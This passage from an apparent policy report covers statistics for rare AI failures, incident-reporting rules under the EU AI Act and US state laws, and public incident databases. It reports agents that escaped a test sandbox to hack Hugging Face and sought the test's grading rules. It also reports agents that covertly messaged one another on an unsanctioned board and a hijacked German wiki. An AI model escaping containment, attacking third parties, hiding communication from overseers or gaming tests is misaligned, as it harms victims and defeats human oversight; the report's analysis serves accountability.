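OpenAI's researchers face the same limits when they replay past conversations through a new model. Sheahan and Carroll calculate that a fault with a true rate of about 3 in 100,000 has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. But an auditor may not recognise a new kind of fault from a single case. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues assumed that their audit of GPT-5.4 would reliably find a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new faults. With about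 700,000 replies, the lowest rate they could expect to detect reliably was 2.9 per 100,000, nearly seven times the rate given by the rule of three.

### A bad configuration in a large average

Suppose that one configuration in the invented service carries 0.1% of the traffic and fails 2% of the time, while the others never fail. It handles 10,000 of the 10 million daily interactions and produces 200 failures a day. The failure rate is 1 in 50,000 interactions across the whole service, but 1 in 50 for people using the faulty configuration.

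A random sample of all traffic would need about 150,000 interactions for a 95% chance of containing at least one of these failures. A sample from the faulty configuration would need only about 150. The firm doesn't know in advance which configuration is faulty, but if it has 400 configurations in total, it can take 150 interactions from each and read only 60,000. At 1,000 configurations, the total reaches 150,000 and the advantage disappears. A large developer's customers may have many more configurations than that.

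A single brand can cover configurations that behave quite differently. In July 2026, OpenAI published test results for new voice models in ChatGPT. On difficult spoken prompts about mental health, the older voice model scored 0.57 out of 1 and its replacement scored 0.84, while the smaller versions of the two scored 0.47 and 0.81. These differences are a reason to report failure rates separately for each model, although the scores do not measure failure rates in ordinary use.

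### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

Now suppose the firm runs a classifier over all 10 million interactions. It catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of sound interactions (both rates are invented). It catches 180 of the 200 failures and raises about 10,000 false alarms, so its precision, the share of its flags that are real failures, is below 2%.

If a person needs two minutes to check each flag, checking a day's flags takes about 340 hours, a full day's work for more than 40 people. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that had to search millions of ChatGPT messages and could not keep up.

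Precision depends on how common the failure is as well as on the classifier. If the firm runs the same classifier on the faulty configuration alone, it still catches the 180 real failures but raises only about 10 false alarms, so 95% of the flags are real. Restricting the search in this way improves precision more than a much better classifier would.

The share of flagged interactions is also a poor estimate of the failure rate. Here it is about 0.102%, some 50 times the true rate of 0.002%. The firm can correct for the classifier's errors:

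true rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (share of failures caught − false alarm rate)

With the right inputs, this calculation gives 1 in 50,000. But if the firm believes the false alarm rate is 0.09% when it is really 0.1%, it gets about 1 in 7,600, more than six times the true rate. When failures are rare, a tiny error in the false alarm rate can affect the result more than everything else in the calculation.

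A safer method is to have people check a random sample of the flags. In a sample of 2,000, about 35 would be real failures, enough to estimate roughly how many failures the classifier catches. Estimating what it misses is harder, because the 20 missed failures are spread among nearly 10 million unflagged interactions. The firm would have to test the classifier on known failures, and those may be easier to spot than the ones it misses in practice.

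### Comparing reports when exposure is unknown

A regulator that collects complaints about many products usually has no usage figures to divide them by. Drug regulators have the same problem, and one of their methods is the proportional reporting ratio. It compares the share of one product's reports that concern a particular harm with the share for all other products. Here is an invented example for AI configurations:

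| | Reports about self-harm | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One configuration | 12 | 200 | 6.0% |
| All other configurations | 60 | 9,800 | 0.61% |

The ratio is 6.0 divided by 0.61, or about 9.8. The 95% interval runs from about 5 to 18, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Drug safety analysts commonly treat a ratio of 2 or more as worth investigating if it is based on at least three reports.

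The configuration can have a ratio of 9.8 and still have a lower rate of self-harm reports than the others, so the ratio does not mean that it is 9.8 times as dangerous. Suppose people had two million conversations with this configuration and five million with the others. It would then have 6 self-harm reports per million conversations, compared with 12 per million for the rest. Self-harm makes up a large share of its reports only because its users report so few other problems.

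The signal can also vanish without anything becoming safer. If a billing error added 1,800 refund complaints to the configuration's reports, its self-harm share would fall to 0.6% and the ratio to about 1. The ratio also depends on who uses the product and who reports problems. A service for people in crisis will attract reports about self-harm however well it responds. A high ratio is a good reason to obtain the conversations and the usage figures, much as the 15 early reports about RotaShield were a reason to start counting vaccinated infants.

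### Testing hundreds of configurations at once

The more comparisons a firm makes, the more alarms it will get by chance. Suppose it checks 1,000 conversations from each of 400 configurations every month, and a sound configuration fails once per 1,000 conversations on average. The table uses these invented figures to compare three rules for when to investigate.

| Rule | False alarms a month if all 400 are sound | Chance of catching a configuration that fails five times as often |
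|---|---|---|
| Four or more failures | 7.6 | 73% |
| Seven or more failures | 0.03 | 24% |
| Four or more failures, then four or more again in 1,000 fresh conversations | 0.14 | 54% |

Under the first rule, the firm investigates seven or eight sound configurations every month, or about 76 if it tracks ten hazards at similar rates. The second rule almost eliminates false alarms, but it misses three quarters of the configurations that have become five times as bad. The third requires a little more testing and does much better than the second. It needs fresh conversations because a chance cluster in the first sample will still be there if the firm recounts the same data.

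The same problem affects proportional reporting ratios. A regulator that compares 400 configurations on 50 kinds of complaint calculates 20,000 ratios, and some will be high by chance. Publishing only the highest would make an ordinary month look alarming.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in crisis

The best-known published estimates of this kind concern ChatGPT users' mental health. For *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of distress and to good and bad replies, had outside clinicians review the guides, and then looked for these signs in real traffic.

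OpenAI published only percentages. Gizmodo converted the suicide and psychosis percentages into numbers of people and messages, using OpenAI's figures of 800 million users and 18 billion messages a week. The last row is calculated the same way.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages | Messages a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% | 9 million |
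| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

All these percentages measure exposure, meaning how often ChatGPT talks to people who may be in crisis. They don't measure how often it responds badly or makes those people worse.

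OpenAI reported only relative changes for bad answers. It estimated that, compared with the August version, a 3 October update to GPT-5 had reduced replies that fell short of its standards by 65% in both difficult mental health conversations and those about suicide and self-harm, and by about 80% for emotional reliance. Without the starting rate, readers can't work out how many bad replies remained. If 10% of replies to the nine million weekly messages with suicidal signs had fallen short, a 65% cut would leave 315,000 bad replies a week, compared with 31,500 if the starting rate had been 1%.

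Clinicians also compared more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Because the comparison was with that older model, it does not confirm the 65%, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. In an automated test on difficult mental health conversations, the share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%. But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built such tests around cases its existing models handled poorly, so they probably exaggerate the improvement, as replaying only complaints does.

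### What critics questioned and what OpenAI has published since

Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* (2025) reports that OpenAI called these conversations "extremely rare" and that critics replied they still involve hundreds of thousands of people. Both are right, because OpenAI was describing a rate and the critics were describing a count. Futurism, citing Wired, raised the more serious objection that OpenAI was relying on its own benchmarks.

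OpenAI did not publish the sample size, the classifier's error rates or any margin of error. It acknowledged that small differences in measurement could change the numbers significantly, and that it had to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases. In the psychosis figures, if 30% of the 1.8 million flagged messages were false alarms, and each came from a different user, they would account for 540,000 of the 560,000 people. That is an extreme case, and OpenAI may have corrected for false alarms, but the published figures are not enough to rule it out.

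The estimates could also be too low, because some people in crisis give no sign that a classifier recognises. There is little public evidence on how many such people classifiers miss. Steven Adler, who formerly led safety research at OpenAI, reported in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages in a million-word exchange that had reinforced one user's delusions. But a classifier has thousands of chances to flag something in an exchange that long, so the case is weak evidence about short conversations.

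Outsiders have since tested a related system, the alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked teenage accounts, and no parent received an alert. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, if 13 independent accounts produce no alerts, the 95% upper bound on the chance of an alert is about 21%.

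OpenAI objected that most of the tests may have ended before alerts were active, because linking an account can take hours to work, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough. If OpenAI is right about most of the tests, the bound applies to new accounts in their first hours and is weak evidence of how the alerts perform in normal operation.

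OpenAI's later updates have not included new estimates of how many users are in crisis. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put weekly users at more than 900 million in February. At the old percentages, that would mean at least 1.35 million people with suicidal signs and 630,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. But we can't assume the percentages have stayed the same. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the product more often and that its user base has become more diverse. Someone who sends more messages in a week has more chances to be flagged, so the share of users flagged could rise even if neither the model nor anyone's health had changed.

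In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that new safeguards improved safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases spread over several conversations. This was another relative gain on difficult internal tests.

The most useful addition came in June, when Williams, Sheahan and colleagues published actual rates of bad replies. Their automated graders found these rates per 100,000 replies in real traffic:

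| Kind of bad reply | GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Encouraging harmful emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |

Emotional reliance became about two and a half times as common, although it was forecast to fall slightly. The improvement on self-harm is much less certain. The samples contained about 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, so the two rates are based on roughly 10 and 26 bad replies, and chance could easily explain the difference.

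These rates are probably not comparable with the October estimates. The June paper covers only the "Thinking" models and leaves out several kinds of traffic, its category for delusions has a different definition, and the measurements are five months apart. Dividing its 3.7 unsafe replies per 100,000 by October's 50 messages per 100,000 with suicidal signs would suggest that about 7% of replies to people at risk are unsafe. The same division for psychosis and mania gives about 52%, which is hard to believe given the 92% score on OpenAI's difficult test.

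### What a regulator would need to check the figures

A regulator could not check OpenAI's estimates from percentages alone. The table compares what the regulator would need with what OpenAI published in October 2025.

| Information | What it would allow the regulator to check | Published? |
|---|---|---|
| The full definitions and grading instructions, with dates | Whether two figures count the same thing | Summaries only |
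| Numbers of users, conversations and messages sampled, and which traffic was left out | The margin of error, and whom the estimate covers | No |
| The classifier's false alarms and misses, measured against clinicians' labels | Whether the estimate is too high or too low | No |
| Counts of bad replies before and after the update | How many remain after a 65% reduction | No |
| All of these by model version, product, language, age group and length of conversation | Whether a good average hides a bad configuration | No |

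The regulator would also need access to some conversations, because OpenAI's calculations could be correct even if the labels were wrong. Reading a purely random sample would be slow, since clinicians would have to review a week of conversations from 100,000 users to find about 70 users with signs of psychosis or mania. Even then, chance alone would leave a range of roughly 0.055% to 0.088% for the estimated rate.

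The clinicians could instead read more of the conversations that the classifier scores highly, then adjust the failure rate for the oversampling. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues suggest this kind of sampling for rare failures. The clinicians would still have to read some low-scoring conversations, because those include the cases the classifier missed. To protect users, they could work on OpenAI's machines, with identifying details removed, and take away only the counts.

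A regulator without that access could still test the classifier on conversations that clinicians had written or labelled, and count its mistakes. This would measure how well the classifier handles those conversations, but not how many of ChatGPT's users are in crisis.

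## Which events must be reported and by whom

The AI reporting rules in the EU and the US states require companies to report particular events, usually only after someone has been seriously harmed. They do not require companies to report failure rates. This approach suits accidents with an obvious victim and cause better than it suits language models, because a model can fail rarely in any one place while being used in thousands of places.

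The table compares the main rules. The EU deadlines come from *Article 73* of the EU AI Act and from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice for makers of the largest models. The state deadlines come from *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

| Rule | Trigger | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to one of the listed grave harms | The system's provider | The national authority where it happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | The Commission has drafted a form; the first report may be incomplete |
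| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The model's provider | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Dates, victims, chain of events, model, evidence and response; later, the causes |
| California, SB 53 | A critical safety incident | Developers of frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Little more than the date and a short summary |
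| New York, RAISE Act, and Illinois, SB 315 (both from January 2027) | Essentially the same as in California | Large developers of frontier models | The state | 72 hours | Much the same as in California |

### High-risk systems

Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

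The European Commission was supposed to explain these terms by August 2025. It published a draft that September, *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), and apparently has not finished it. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still lists it as a draft in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, an overview written after the 2026 amendments. The overview also dates the reporting duty from December 2027, when the high-risk rules start.

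Under the draft, harm to health is serious if, for example, it puts someone in hospital. An indirect link is enough, as when software misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The provider must report the harm if it would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without the malfunction. Harm caused by a user's unexpected mistake does not count. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they are significant and on a large scale, because the Commission does not want authorities to receive a stream of reports that need no action.

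A deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider immediately, which under the draft means within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. The provider must investigate the incident, and must inform the authority before changing the system in a way that could affect a later search for the causes. The draft's examples of such changes include software updates and configuration changes, so a provider that wants to correct a hosted system within the hour may have to notify the authority first.

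In sectors that already have equivalent reporting laws, including energy, finance and medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental rights breaches. Reports of other harms go to the sector's own authority, so two products built on the same model can fail in the same way but have their failures reported to different authorities.

### The largest general-purpose models

Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no number of days. The code of practice allows two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way of showing compliance.

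The initial report covers what happened, to whom and with which model, and what the company has done about it. The company then provides updates at least every four weeks. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it must explain the cause, including the inputs and outputs involved, any safeguards that failed, and related patterns in its monitoring data. Signatories also agree to look for incidents in news and police reports, research papers and social media, and to tell downstream modifiers and users where they can report incidents.

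On 4 November 2025, the Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm act legal, suggests that the form should have a field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This would help an authority following one case for months to tell the reports apart.

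A bigger flaw is that the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, not for models. The code fills the gap with its own list, which includes cybersecurity breaches, although the Act's definition does not mention them.

### American states and the federal government

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that the three state laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident. Three of its four categories require actual harm. They cover death or injury from stolen or altered model weights, death or injury from loss of control of a model, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must demonstrate "materially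 increased catastrophic risk".

The laws also leave out smaller companies. New York's, for example, applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

No federal law clearly requires a company to report that its agents have broken out of a test and attacked someone. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then wrote to a general public inbox. They also report that Google took nearly two months to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when a newspaper asked.

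The federal measures of autumn 2026 concern controls inside companies. In September, six companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to layers of controls and audits. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that they had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The commitments are voluntary. An auditor might discover an unreported incident, but probably long after a warning would have helped the victim.

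### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model could find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July.

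METR, which OpenAI allowed to investigate, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored, whereas early accounts held that they had wanted the answers. Hiding the answers better would not stop an agent that is looking for the grading rules.

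California officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September. Since nobody was injured, only the deception category could apply, and Arnold and Llerena find each of its elements debatable. The agents may have deceived OpenAI, or they may have used every means available without hiding anything. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company, so the exception for tests arguably does not apply. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest to establish, because the breach cost little and was far removed from mass injury or destruction.

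A company owes a report only if it meets all these conditions at once, and it may not know whether it does until it has investigated. Arnold and Llerena object that reporting is supposed to produce this information. According to the Los Angeles Times, California sued OpenAI over the same breach in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made it foreseeable. The state had no clear right to a report about the breach.

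OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, though lawyers disagree about whether it had to. One dispute is about harm. Fischer and Presta point out that the breach killed or injured nobody, disrupted no critical infrastructure, and did no serious damage to property, so it arguably falls outside the Act's definition. The Commission's guidelines and the code both count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The guidelines are not binding, but OpenAI has signed the code. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

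The other dispute is whether the duty covers the unreleased model. Huxiu's Chinese legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. On that reading, a model that a company keeps for itself may never trigger the duty. Andrš (2026), however, argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. OpenAI has a weaker excuse in this case because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and only the other model is described as unreleased.

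Developers often run their most capable models internally first, sometimes with safeguards turned off. The narrow reading would oddly give the AI Office the least right to hear about these models.

Despite the legal doubts, the AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation, Fischer and Presta report. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they have had, where these affected the EU, and what the companies have changed, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

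### Agents on a German wiki

OpenAI's agents also took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there over two months to pass messages to one another. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes how outside researchers discovered the takeover. OpenAI confirmed the episode on 5 September 2026 and called it a case of misalignment. Two days later the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report, but did not say when the report had arrived or which provision it came under.

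Since the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, the event is hard to fit under any provision. TNW concludes that such an event has no obvious deadline, because the code sets deadlines by the kind of harm.

Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that OpenAI filed anyway because it had just said that the industry needed to disclose more, so a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. Under the code, reporting is also "not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes it easier to report in doubtful cases. But the Commission confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI did not file a formal report on another security incident, known as RubyGems. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company. Because the reporting threshold is so vague, the company largely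 decides which events enter the official record.

A clearer threshold would not help when a provider fails to notice an incident. The EU deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of it, and OpenAI's monitoring had not caught the wiki incident. The code lists public forums among the places a signatory may watch for unusual patterns of use, but it does not require signatories to watch them.

### A fault that appears under one firm's prompt

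The breaches left traces that security staff know how to look for, but a dangerous answer to a customer leaves fewer. Suppose the software firm behind the appliance assistant adds a line to its system prompt about avoiding engineers' visits. Its fine-tuned model then tells a customer who smells gas to relight the burner, and the customer is burned and spends two nights in hospital. The fine-tuned model gives safe advice without the line, and the developer's original model gives safe advice even with it.

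The retailer probably hears of the problem first, through a complaint about the cooker that may not mention the assistant. The retailer has no duty under the AI Act to tell anyone, because the assistant is not a high-risk system. The software firm has no duty either, even if the retailer passes the complaint on. Its fine-tuning used far too little computation to make it the provider of a general-purpose model.

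The developer may have to report the case if its model has systemic risk. Two nights in hospital would probably count as serious harm to health, and the European Commission's code says that a model may have many versions, including fine-tuned ones. The developer would then have 15 days to report from the moment it learned of its model's involvement. But nobody has to tell the developer, which is the only company with a possible duty to report and the one furthest from the accident. It may hear of the case from a newspaper or a lawyer, or it may never hear of it.

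Even a developer that hears about the complaint can easily dismiss it, because its original model gives a safe answer to the customer's question. To reproduce the fault, the developer must run the fine-tuned weights with the software firm's prompt. It has both if the firm used the developer's hosted service, but neither if the firm downloaded an open-weight model.

None of the state laws would require a report, because the advice did not involve stolen weights, a model out of control, a catastrophe or deception of the developer.

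If a manufacturer builds an AI model into a restaurant cooker to decide when to shut off the gas, the system is high-risk. After an accident, the restaurant must tell the manufacturer, and the manufacturer must report to the national authority, which notifies the Commission. Article 73 does not require any of them to inform the developer of the underlying model, even though other products that use the model may have the same fault. The Commission could pass the warning on, since the AI Office is part of it, but only if someone recognises that the model was at fault.

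Contracts could close much of this gap without a new law. A developer could require every customer of its hosted service to report serious harm within a few days and to include the model's version number and the system prompt. The developer could put the same term in the licence of an open-weight model but would have no way of knowing who ignored it.

### Harm spread thinly over many uses

Suppose the assistant gives its dangerous reply 50 times a month across all retailers, and one in every 100 such replies puts someone in hospital. After two months and 100 dangerous replies, there is a 37% chance that nobody has been hospitalised. After six months, that chance is about 5%. A rule triggered by serious harm can therefore leave the fault unreported for months. A rule triggered by ten similar dangerous replies would require a report within a week if the firm was checking for them.

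Some failures cause harm that no one can attribute to them in any individual case. Suppose a chatbot encourages emotional dependence, and this raises psychiatric admissions among its users from 100 to 120 a year. The chance that the chatbot caused any given admission is about 17%. One passage of the European Commission's draft suggests that providers have to report only where a link is more likely than not. Under that rule, the provider would report none of the 120 admissions, even though the chatbot caused 20 of them. The harm from RotaShield also became clear only when investigators compared rates.

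The draft guidance already accepts a pattern as an incident when it involves fundamental rights. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity, which shows up only across many decisions. A similar rule for health could require a report when the measured rate of a dangerous kind of reply rises sharply. The increase OpenAI measured from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 in replies encouraging emotional reliance would be an obvious candidate. No current rule clearly required the company to report that change.

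### One incident or many

The laws also do not specify how to count a failure that recurs. The Hugging Face breach could be one incident, or one for each of the roughly 700 agents that took part. The wiki could be one incident lasting two months, or thousands, one for each unauthorised post. The Act does not define what counts as one incident, so when the Commission asks a company how many it has had, the answer depends on how the company counts.

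The code of practice comes closest to a rule. It lets a company include several similar serious incidents in its report on the first if they occur within the reporting period and the company meets the first one's deadlines. But the code does not define "similar". Two burns from the appliance assistant look alike, but one may come from the software firm's prompt and the other from a wrong page in a manual. One faulty update could also cause a burn in one home and carbon monoxide poisoning in another.

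Counting by victim gives a large number that depends heavily on how many people use the product. Counting by cause is more useful for prevention, but a company seldom knows the cause within 15 days. It could instead open a case for each configuration and type of harm, then merge cases when an investigation finds a shared cause. Each case would need a running total of victims and some measure of exposure. Otherwise a fault that has hurt 500 people would look the same in the statistics as one that has hurt one.

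EU medical device law already lets manufacturers send periodic summaries of similar incidents once they know the cause. The same rule would suit language models, because one unresolved fault can produce the same bad reply every day.

### The case for reporting near misses

The code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. It mentions near misses as a reason to reassess a company's safety framework, and final incident reports should include related near-miss data, but no one has to report a near miss on its own. Hennis describes the result as two tiers, with a low threshold for what companies track and a high one for what they report to the authorities.

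GovAI recommends requiring reports of near misses and of events during training, testing and internal use. Such reports might have helped before the Hugging Face breach. According to Huxiu, an investigation by safety experts found that OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communication during testing in May but let training continue. If an authority had learned of this in May, two months before the first attack, it could have asked how well the agents were isolated.

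Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report to depend on how much an event would change the public's or the government's understanding of risk. A company would report unexpected behaviour, signs of dangerous abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and security failures, whether or not anyone was hurt. They argue that a wide range of events can reasonably trigger a report if the report is short, and that legislators could keep narrower triggers for more demanding disclosures. Regulators would also need the power to adjust the list, because a surprising event may become routine within a year.

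More reports would not help much if they contained as little as current state laws require. After the July breach, Arnold and Llerena listed what outsiders still did not know, including how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings. METR's investigation answered some such questions, but only because OpenAI agreed to it. GovAI notes that the voluntary investigations so far were limited in scope and left important questions open. It recommends mandatory independent investigations of incidents and near misses that are serious enough, plans for fixing the failures, and follow-up to check that companies carry out those plans. Other developers should learn the lessons too, but EU rules do not routinely ensure that they do.

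GovAI also proposes trying out safe harbours, in which an authority promises not to use a company's report to punish it if the company reports promptly and honestly. The code's statement about wrongdoing offers less protection because it does not rule out a penalty. The Commission can now fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's lawsuit is unlikely to encourage other companies to volunteer information, even though it concerns OpenAI's safeguards and not its candour.

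### The case against

The most obvious objection to requiring reports of near misses is volume, because almost every dangerous reply is a near miss. By OpenAI's own measurement, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm or suicide in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. At that rate, a service with 10 million replies a day would have to file 370 reports a day for this fault alone. No authority could investigate that many, and a new kind of failure could easily go unnoticed among them.

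A company could solve most of this by reporting common faults each quarter as rates for each version of its model, and sending individual reports only about new or especially dangerous events. Arnold and Llerena likewise suggest periodic, aggregated and sometimes anonymous reports. For urgent cases, they would accept a short notice first and a full account after the company has dealt with the problem. This would limit the burden on engineers still trying to stop an attack.

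Someone also has to read the reports and be free to act on them. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict what agencies may share from companies' assessments of their internal use of AI. A warning relevant to national security could then stay in a state office that lacks the staff to understand it.

Companies' reluctance to look for problems is harder to deal with. A company that searches its logs finds near misses, has to report them, and appears more dangerous than a competitor that never searched. A duty that applies only to companies that carry out a risk assessment also discourages looking, since they can avoid the duty by assessing less. A safe harbour reduces the penalty for finding a problem but gives companies no reason to start searching, so the law would also have to set a minimum amount of monitoring, as Arnold and Llerena suggest for risk assessments.

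A safe harbour could let a negligent company gain immunity just by reporting an event quickly. A legislator could limit the protection to fines for the reported event, withdraw it if the company hid something or repeated the failure, and leave victims free to sue. These limits make the protection less attractive to companies, and nobody has yet tested what balance would work for AI, which is a good reason to run a trial, as GovAI proposes, before writing a permanent rule.

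### Open models and small deployers

Nearly all these proposals focus on a handful of large developers. That is sensible for agents that break out of laboratories, since few companies can build them. It is less sensible for bad advice, because the only ones who can connect a model's reply with an injury may be the software firm, its 200 retailers or anyone running a downloaded model. The main reporting duties don't cover them unless their product is high-risk.

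Open-weight models strengthen the argument for requiring reports from the companies that build products on them. The original developer receives no logs, so a rule that applies only when the developer knows of an incident will rarely take effect. A fault in the published weights can also reach hundreds of products whose makers have never heard of one another, and each maker may see one odd accident and dismiss it.

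The argument against a duty to report is the burden on small firms, many of which have no lawyer or safety staff. Requiring a full EU report with a root cause analysis would be unreasonable for a shop with three employees. A short form would be more realistic. It could cover the model and version, the system prompt, the relevant part of the conversation and what happened afterwards, and the firm could send it to an authority that passes it to the developer. The duty might apply only to death or serious injury, with voluntary reports for everything else. US reporting of adverse events after vaccination also combines the two, since it is mandatory for manufacturers and voluntary for families.

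Such a form would also be open to users, who sometimes know about an injury before any company does. People who deliberately remove a downloaded model's safeguards would not use it, because they have no reason to report themselves.

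## What incident databases show and what they leave out

Reporting laws cover only the most serious AI incidents, and the reports go to authorities, not the public, so most people learn of harm from AI through the press. Four public collections try to track this harm: the AI Incident Database, a monitor run by the OECD, the AIAAIC repository and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. None of them can require companies to report incidents.

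### How the four collections are made

| Collection | What it includes | Where its reports come from | Who classifies them |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part | Submissions from anyone, mostly news articles, plus court filings and official documents | Human editors, with some help from software |
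| OECD monitor | Harm that AI led to directly or indirectly, and hazards that could lead to harm | News articles | Software |
| AIAAIC repository | Sudden events that become public and cause, or could cause, harm | Public sources and submissions | Its editors |
| MIT tracker | Whatever the AI Incident Database includes | The AI Incident Database | A language model |

The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018 and held 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to McGregor's *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026). Several reports can describe one incident. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, counted 1,597 incidents in a 27 July copy of the database.

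Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) tells editors to look for a specific event and to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. A wrong answer that nobody relies on usually doesn't qualify. Under these rules, the appliance assistant's advice to relight a burner becomes an incident if the customer is burned, and a near harm if a neighbour turns off the gas in time. If the software firm only finds 50 such replies in its logs, editors would probably file them as an "issue", meaning a hazard without an event.

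The OECD monitor operates on a larger scale than the AI Incident Database and relies less on human judgement. Its software selects news stories, labels them and writes a short reason for each decision. In autumn 2026 it listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards. One entry was a study in which AI agents in a simulated environment developed their own shorthand. The AI Incident Database would normally exclude it because nothing happened outside the test.

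AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) defines an incident as a "sudden known or unknown event", as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues. Read strictly, this definition would exclude harm that builds up slowly, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

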